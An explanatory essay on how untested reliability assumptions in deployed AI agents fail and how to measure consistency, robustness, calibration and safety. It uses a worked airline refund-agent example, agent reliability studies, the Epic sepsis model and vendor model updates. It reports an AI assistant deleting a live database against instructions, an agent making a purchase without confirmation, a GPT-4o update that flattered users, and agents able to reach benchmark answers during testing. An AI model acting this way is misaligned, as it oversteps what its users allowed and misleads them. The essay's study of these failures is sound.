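# Untested reliability assumptions in deployed AI systems, and how trust changes after a failure

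## What it means to take reliability for granted

Reliability is how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs, under varying conditions and over time. People who build, buy, use or regulate AI systems seldom observe it directly. They see that a system passed its tests and infer that it will work in their own setting, that it will keep working, and that something will catch its errors. An untested reliability assumption is a claim of this kind that could have been checked but wasn't. It may be right, but people tend to notice such assumptions only after a failure.

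*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-known failures of this kind from 2024 and 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In each case, internal assessments had rated the system as capable.

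### The refund agent

An invented example helps keep the terms apart. An airline buys an AI agent to decide refund requests. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. This refund agent reads a passenger's message, looks up the booking and the fare rules, and then pays or refuses the refund. Before launch, it decided 90% of test requests correctly. An employee reviews large refunds before they are paid, and an automatic check screens the rest. "Large" can mean above $500, the limit in a similar airline example by Rabanser and colleagues. An outside vendor owns the underlying model and may update it.

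### Reliability and safety

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives almost the same definition but states it as a probability. Both definitions tie reliability to a requirement and a set of conditions, so calling a system "reliable" without naming the conditions is an incomplete claim. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

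An average success rate is different from reliability because it doesn't show which requests are likely to fail. The refund agent's 90% success rate could mean that it always gets one recognisable kind of request wrong, such as bookings with a connecting flight on another carrier, and the airline could then send those to staff. It could also mean that every request has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, in which case the airline can't tell in advance which ones to send.

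Safety is about whether harm stays within acceptable bounds when a system fails. Leveson's chemical plant is reliable but unsafe, because it makes its product on schedule while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. The refund agent would also be reliable but unsafe if it paid every valid claim correctly but skipped the identity check whenever a caller volunteered a booking number. An agent that passed every third request to staff for no good reason would be unreliable and annoying but safe, since it would only waste the airline's time.

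"Fails" has to refer to the whole system here, because harm can occur even when every part works. The legs and software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander both met their specifications, but the lander crashed after the software read the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut down the engines.

Writers differ on whether reliability includes safety. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability, but they leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide rare, severe harm. Given that exclusion, it seems clearer to treat "reliability" and "safety" as separate terms.

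### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the usual reference on the subject, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) use vulnerability to distinguish trust from confidence. Someone trying out the refund agent for fun may feel confident in it, but a passenger owed $400 has something to lose.

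Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information from chatbots, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

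Examples of people relying on systems they don't trust are just as easy to find. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them, mostly for fear of looking foolish. Instead, they constantly used the AI, even though they doubted it. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews are enough to show that trust and reliance can diverge in both directions, but not how common this is.

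Philosophers disagree over whether anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, holds that trusting leaves a person open to betrayal, whereas relying on an alarm clock leaves them open only to disappointment. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), some writers conclude that trust in artefacts is a category mistake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from the same distinction but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people do attribute intent to AI models, so reliance alone is too thin a notion, and that trust in a model to keep to a particular "contract" can be warranted or unwarranted. Lee and See's definition avoids this dispute because it treats trust as an expectation, which can be right or wrong whatever the machine is.

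Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand, so a person who expects little from a poor tool has calibrated trust. Lee and See describe cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

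Calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a stricter standard for reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose an employee knows that the refund agent is right nine times in ten but cannot tell which decisions are wrong. Over 100 requests, her trust is calibrated whether she accepts every decision and passes about ten errors or rejects every decision and discards about 90 correct ones.

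The remaining pairs separate in the same way, and the refund agent can supply a case for each.

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Trust | The agent has worked dependably for months, but staff who remember its predecessor expect mistakes. |
| Reliability | Reliance | The agent works dependably, but the airline has switched it off during a contract dispute. |
| Calibrated trust | Reliability | The agent's decisions vary from run to run, and staff expect exactly that. |
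| Safety | Trust | The airline can reverse any payment, so errors cost little, but the finance team expects many of them. |
| Reliance | Safety | Staff act on every decision, including payments to strangers who guessed a booking number. |
| Calibrated trust | Safety | Staff know how often the agent pays the wrong person, and nobody can recover the money. |

### When an assumption is unexamined

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The crew member whose job was to close them was asleep. The first officer normally stayed on deck to see them shut, but he had gone up to the wheelhouse before departure to save time, which Leveson notes was common practice. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized, and 193 people died.

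The captain's belief that the doors were shut meets three conditions which together make an assumption unexamined:

- **A decision depends on it.** He sailed because he took the doors to be closed.
- **Nobody has tested it for this setting.** Closed doors on earlier crossings told him nothing about this one.
- **Nobody has the job of noticing if it becomes false.** On paper the first officer did. In practice the job had lapsed.

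An assumption behind a decision is load-bearing if the decision would change were it false. The airline may assume that its agent answers within a minute, and still deploy it if answers take three. It would not deploy an agent that paid strangers, so its assumption that the agent won't do this is load-bearing. Dewar (2009) writes in *A taxonomy of assumptions* that the planning method he helped develop at RAND, a US research organisation, is used to find assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

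The condition about noticing is needed because a true assumption can become false. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) divide the mistaken assumptions behind accidents into those that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong. In February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that a preliminary military investigation blamed a targeting database that had mislabeled the site for at least a decade. Santoro points out that a human reading the same entry would have made the same mistake.

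Taking reliability for granted differs from accepting a risk, which means that somebody with the authority to do so has estimated the risk and chosen to bear it. For example, an airline accepts a risk if it calculates that wrong refunds will cost $20,000 a month and approves that loss. The estimate may still rest on an unexamined assumption. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. Boeing had assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

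A documented limitation is a weakness that someone has found and written down. Two years before the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit recorded leaking valves, bad gauges and safety devices that did not work. The company knew about these problems but never made sure that anyone fixed them. But a manager who supposed, without checking, that they had been fixed would have held an unexamined assumption about the repairs.

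Some possibilities are ones that nobody could have conceived of, but people claim this too readily. Leveson describes a common bias toward judging an event impossible when one cannot think of a way for it to happen. A fairer test is whether someone in the decision-maker's position, with the knowledge then available, could have written the possibility down and asked about it. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, which were by definition conceivable.

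### Hard cases

Whether an assumption is unexamined depends on the evidence for it, not on whether it is true. The *Herald*'s doors were presumably shut on nearly every crossing, so the captain's belief that they were shut was usually correct, but it was no better supported on those days than on the night of the accident. Counting incidents will therefore undercount unexamined assumptions, since most of them do no damage on most days. A few years before the accident, a sister ship had made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

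An assumption is harder to classify when the person or alarm meant to monitor it can't detect a relevant change. The tank at Bhopal had a high-temperature alarm, but when the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the alarm's threshold and so lost its early warning. An alarm or a person that could not detect the change should not count as somebody noticing. By the same reasoning, suppose an airline has not tested its vendor's updates, but an analyst compares refund decisions before and after each one. The airline's assumption is untested but not unexamined. If the analyst sees only monthly totals, the assumption is probably unexamined too.

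The vendor may also have tested its new model on refund requests and found a problem that the airline has not heard about. The claim that the model is reliable then remains unexamined for the airline, because what the vendor knows does not inform the airline's decision.

### From "it passed its tests" to "we can rely on it"

Written out in full, the usual inference about the refund agent has four premises:

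1. **Average success implies dependable behaviour.** The agent was right on 90% of test requests, so it will handle requests of the same kind dependably.
2. **Test conditions match use.** The test requests resemble what passengers actually send.
3. **Nothing important has changed.** The model, the fare rules and the passengers are still much as they were at the time of the test.
4. **Safeguards catch what remains.** The employee and the automatic check will stop the bad decisions that get through.

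Therefore the airline can rely on the agent.

People have an understandable reason to take reliability for granted. In an interview with MIT News, Leveson explained that engineers could once test simple electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. A passed test was then nearly enough to show that a machine was reliable. Engineers can no longer test systems this way when they contain a lot of software, but people still draw the same conclusion from a passed test.

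The premises also depend on one another. If the safeguards caught every error, faults in the other three premises would take up only staff time, so the airline can come to rely heavily on the employee and the automatic check without anyone having decided that it should. How well they catch errors depends on how many reach them. A reviewer who can handle ten bad decisions in a hundred may miss many more when there are thirty.

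Even if all four premises are true, someone at the airline still has to judge how much error the use can tolerate before drawing the conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. In some industries, engineers write out the whole argument, with evidence for each step, as a safety case.

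Different parties tend to make different assumptions, though the division is rough. Developers are most likely to assume that a system with a good average success rate is reliable, because agent evaluations usually report the average. Deployers such as the airline rely on somebody else's tests when they buy a system, so they assume that the test conditions match their own. NIST warns that a developer may see a system's characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys it. Users tend to assume that the system hasn't changed. A passenger who got a correct answer in March can't see that the vendor replaced the model in April. Regulators tend to assume that safeguards work, partly because an outsider can more easily confirm that a human reviewer exists than measure what the reviewer catches. The airline also makes this assumption, since it employs the reviewer.

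## When a high success rate is taken for reliability

The airline's first premise is that the refund agent's 90% average is evidence of dependable behaviour, but very different patterns of failure can produce that figure. To tell these patterns apart, Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power, car safety and process control, where engineers judge a system on more than its average performance. They found four concerns common to these fields. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when the conditions or the wording change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is whether the harm stays limited when it does fail. The researchers turned these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

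### Two refund agents with the same average

Suppose the airline receives ten types of refund request in equal numbers. An erratic agent that gets each type right nine times in ten has the same 90% success rate as a steady agent that always gets nine types right and the tenth wrong.

Outcome consistency distinguishes the two agents. The tester runs each task several times, notes the share of runs that succeed, p, and computes (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1, while the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, the lowest score possible for an agent with an average success rate of 90%.

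| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Chance that a request succeeds in all of five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Chance that a request succeeds in at least one of five runs | 99.999% | 90% |

The steady agent is easier to manage, because once the airline knows which type of claim it gets wrong, staff can handle those claims instead. The erratic agent may pay one passenger and refuse another in identical circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. A passenger with an invalid claim can also keep asking. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a wrong payment, five attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one.

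One advantage of random errors is that repetition can cancel them. If the airline ran the erratic agent five times before paying anything and took the majority decision, about 99% of its decisions would be right, provided that the errors were independent, but it would pay for five runs instead of one. Repetition would not correct the steady agent's errors on the tenth type. The steady agent is easier to manage only after someone has found the failing type, and until then the same group of passengers gets the wrong answer every time.

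The relevant row of the table depends on the job. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure resembles failure in the deployment. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one needs only one success, while an airline that bears the consequences of the first attempt needs every attempt to be right.

Five runs are also too few to show that a particular request is safe to automate. A request with a 90% chance of success will pass all five more often than not. It would take 29 successes in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation, because such a request has a less than 5% chance of passing that many. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from differences between tasks, and gives a margin of uncertainty with the result.

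### How the study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Tau-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes, and scores an agent by whether the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified ones.

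Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set its temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the servers. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They had another model reword each instruction five times, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users.
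- They made 20% of the agent's calls to outside tools fail, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
- They changed the format of data and tools without changing the content, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of the run for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was.

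### Consistency

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores mean little without accuracy figures. The least accurate agent succeeded on 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 because it mostly failed the same tasks each time, while another agent was right 71% of the time and scored 0.71.

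The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of time and computing also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

Consistency figures from before the final version of the study are too low because the original formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes and one failure.

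### Robustness

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If the refund agent's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% when passengers wrote "flight got cancelled, money back pls" instead of a full sentence, its prompt robustness would be 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9.

The models handled failing tools and changed formats well, with many scoring close to 1 on both. Scores for rewording varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard. On tau-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The team's explanation is that a slight misreading does limited damage in a customer-service task, where only a few actions are valid, but can start an entirely different search on the open web.

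The test itself may partly explain why an agent could survive a server failure but not a typo. In the team's published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. At those rates, only about one fault in ten would reach the agent, so a 20% failure rate would produce visible errors in roughly 2% of all calls. The high scores for handling faults are therefore weaker evidence than the 20% rate suggests.

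### Predictability

Calibration compares an agent's confidence with its results. The tester sorts decisions into bands of similar confidence and measures the gap in each band between average confidence, c, and actual accuracy, a. Each gap counts in proportion to the band's share of all decisions, n/N:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

If the refund agent reported 98% confidence in every decision and was right 90% of the time, it would score 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If it reported 90% every time, it would score a perfect 1, but its confidence would still not help staff choose which decisions to check.

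Discrimination measures that second ability. It takes every possible pair of one successful and one failed task and computes the share in which the agent was more confident about the success:

discrimination = pairs with higher confidence in the success / all pairs

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can discriminate well even if it is overconfident throughout. The airline could then automate the half of its decisions with the highest confidence and send the others to staff.

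Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The dashboard's discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80%, has the lowest score. Even on tau-bench, which is closest to the refund agent's work, most models' confidence was almost no help in identifying which tasks they had got right. Confidence was modestly informative only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

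Faulty tests can distort these measures too. When the team put the 24 flawed airline tasks back, the agents looked more overconfident, because the answer key marked some correct solutions as wrong.

### Safety

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does when it breaks one. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For tasks with a violation, the worst one counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and the harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights. The full formula is:

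safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose one refund agent commits a minor breach in 4% of requests, and another pays a stranger in 1% of them. If the minor breach has a severity weight of 0.25 and the wrong payment has a weight of 1, the first agent scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 and the second scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An airline would not consider them equally safe. The safety score can hide a rare but severe failure, just as an overall average can, so the airline would need to look at the violations themselves.

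Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a concern for any agent that handles refunds. The study describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents on the dashboard have a harm score below 0.5, meaning that their violations were on average worse than "medium".

Real incidents illustrate both halves of the score. Replit's assistant failed on harm severity when it deleted a live database, the kind of action that may be impossible to undo. Tests that reworded the task might also have shown whether the assistant still followed the instruction against deletion. OpenAI's Operator failed on compliance when it bought something without getting the required confirmation, which would have been a violation even if the user had wanted the item.

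Rabanser and colleagues conclude that their measures could have exposed both weaknesses before release. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and tested neither product. Five runs would also have a more than 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

### How much reliability has improved

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy rose rapidly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

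Part of this contrast comes from the scale. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy runs from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability has less room to rise, because even weak agents score well on robustness and can score well on consistency. Comparing how far scores fall short of perfect is fairer. Between the lowest and highest scores, that shortfall shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so reliability still improves less, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

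The team lists further limitations. The two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the language model used to judge safety makes mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers during the test, for instance through copies online, and blocked the routes it found before publishing the final results.

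### Newer models

The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, but other researchers have since run repeated tests on newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly the same average but very different patterns of failure.

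| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 58% | 57% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra resembles the steady refund agent and Kimi K3 the erratic one. A company that saw only the averages would think the two models were interchangeable. The counts reflect some robustness as well as consistency, because the simulated customer's wording varied from run to run and technical errors counted as failures.

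An average can also hide a category of work that often goes wrong. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 67%, but it succeeded on only 50% of travel bookings, compared with 81% of retail tasks. Failures were not easy to spot either. In about two-thirds of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent changed a record, finished normally, and received no explicit error from its last tool call.

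Coding agents with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks they had selected for difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67% and GPT-6 Astra 64%, too close to separate statistically. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9.

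The same test shows that a stable average score is not evidence that a model performs consistently on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score changed less between repeats than any other model's, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most, because the changes cancelled out across 100 tasks. Someone who reran the whole benchmark and got the same score would learn very little about whether any one task would succeed again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 on every repeat, so a single run could have made up to 12 unreliable successes look reliable.

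### Whether better models would make the measures redundant

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in ways that call for different precautions. Sufficiently capable models might make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

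The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At a 99% average, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96, so measuring it adds little information. How much the remaining errors matter depends on how many there are and how serious they are. With 10,000 refund requests a month, a 99% success rate still leaves 100 wrong decisions. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They say this is a judgement and could be wrong.

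The newer results support their reply, but not all of their pessimism. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, 65% against 58%, but it passed only 128 tasks in every one of the 20 runs, while GPT-6 Astra passed 231. This suggests that developers can greatly improve consistency without raising average success, so consistency is worth measuring separately.

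Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless, so they let users drop or reweight a measure. There is no similar reason for a refund agent to vary its decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures, reports them separately instead of averaging them, and has testers set a minimum for each before the runs begin. The airline could likewise decide in advance how consistent the agent must be on each type of request, and have its staff keep handling any type where the agent falls short.

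## When test results are taken to hold in use and over time

The airline's second and third premises are that its test requests resemble what passengers send, and that nothing important has changed since the test. Consistency from run to run supports neither, because a consistent agent can still meet cases that nobody tested. The premises can fail in four ways: passengers send different requests, the agent works from wrong or outdated data, the vendor changes the model, or the airline changes how it measures quality. A change in measurement doesn't directly harm passengers, but it can make the agent's performance look unchanged when it has worsened or improved.

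### Different cases

Suppose the refund agent is right on 95% of simple bookings and 70% of bookings that involve a partner airline. If a fifth of the test requests involve the partner, the agent's average accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. During a strike at the partner, half of all requests may involve it, and average accuracy would then fall to 82.5%. Wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 175 per thousand requests, even though the agent has not changed.

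One well-documented test result that did not hold in use comes from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the same measure as the discrimination score for agents, applied to patients with and without sepsis, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

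In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent check of the model, using records from 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes during these stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

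Epic disputed the study, partly over the alert threshold, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it could not have raised the 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Different patients explain only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and left out alerts that came after a clinician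 had acted. Singh thought Epic had answered a question of little use to a hospital, though he did not think it had done the analysis wrongly.

The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a later study of nine hospitals summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled score of 0.65 across 922,754 cases and attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to something other than chance. Samples this large can produce such a high percentage from small differences, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites large ones, with outside checks ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

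Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original version, which ran silently on the same encounters, scored 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

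The new version still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of the cases in the study, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more cases than expected, and the software would still appear to work normally.

### Wrong or outdated data

Santoro instead attributes the 2021 result to Michigan's records rather than to the model. In this account, the records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with test results and vital signs entered late or in fields the model could not read, so a clinician working from the same records would also have been misled.

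Most of the evidence suggests that the original model was more to blame than poor records. Singh blamed the definition of sepsis and the timing of its onset, not the quality of the records. If poor records had been the main problem, a new model using records from the same hospitals should not have helped much, yet the second version outperformed the first at all four health systems, including Michigan. This comparison makes it hard to rule out the original model as a cause, but it isn't conclusive, because the records date from 2023 to 2025 and each site had tuned the new version on its own past data, which may have helped it handle gaps in local records.

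Missing data do limit the new version. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care if the laboratory has not yet produced the patient's blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the results. An alert setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

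Santoro's broader distinction between training data and the information a model processes in use is still useful, because errors in each need different repairs. The outdated targeting database behind the Minab missile strike is an example of bad information in use.

The refund agent could fail in the same way if its fare table still listed a $100 cancellation fee that the airline dropped in June. The agent would read the table correctly and deduct $100 from every refund. Rerunning the original test would not reveal the error if the answer key came from the same table, so someone would have to compare the table with the airline's current rules. A good way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to give a competent employee exactly what the agent saw. If the employee makes the same mistake, a better model probably won't help.

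### Equal scores, different models

An equal score on the same test is weak evidence that a new model will work as well in use as the one it replaces, though a vendor may offer it as reassurance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) explains why. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but work in different ways. The test gives no reason to prefer one of them, and a developer may treat them as interchangeable.

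The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of 0.1 points, but their scores varied far more on pixelated versions of the images. Models that grade photographs of the retina also diverged on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

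A refund test could have the same weakness. Suppose every valid medical claim in the test has a doctor's letter attached, and no invalid claim has an attachment. A version of the agent that learns to read the letter and a version that learns to approve any claim with an attachment would both get full marks. If passengers later attach holiday photographs to invalid claims, the second version will approve them. Adding a few claims with irrelevant attachments to the test would distinguish the two versions, while adding more claims like the existing ones would not.

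Underspecification also means that when a model fails in a new setting, the training data and method may not be to blame, since the same process with a different seed might have produced a model that works there. For the same reason, a good result in the new setting is evidence about the particular model the airline tried, and a retrained successor has to be tested again.

### Changed models

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's automated test results generally looked good before release. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but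 no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company now thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

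OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so businesses that relied on ChatGPT had no particular reason to retest that week.

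Answers can also get worse without a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes such a decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems they described. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Willison (2025) quoted the dates of two faults from the company's status page. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month, and its impact grew in the last week.

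A similar episode followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In March, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default because some users faced very long waits. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon found the agent less intelligent. Later that month, Anthropic made a faulty change to how the agent stored past work, and in April an instruction to write less hurt the quality of its code.

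| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Fault affecting Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 |
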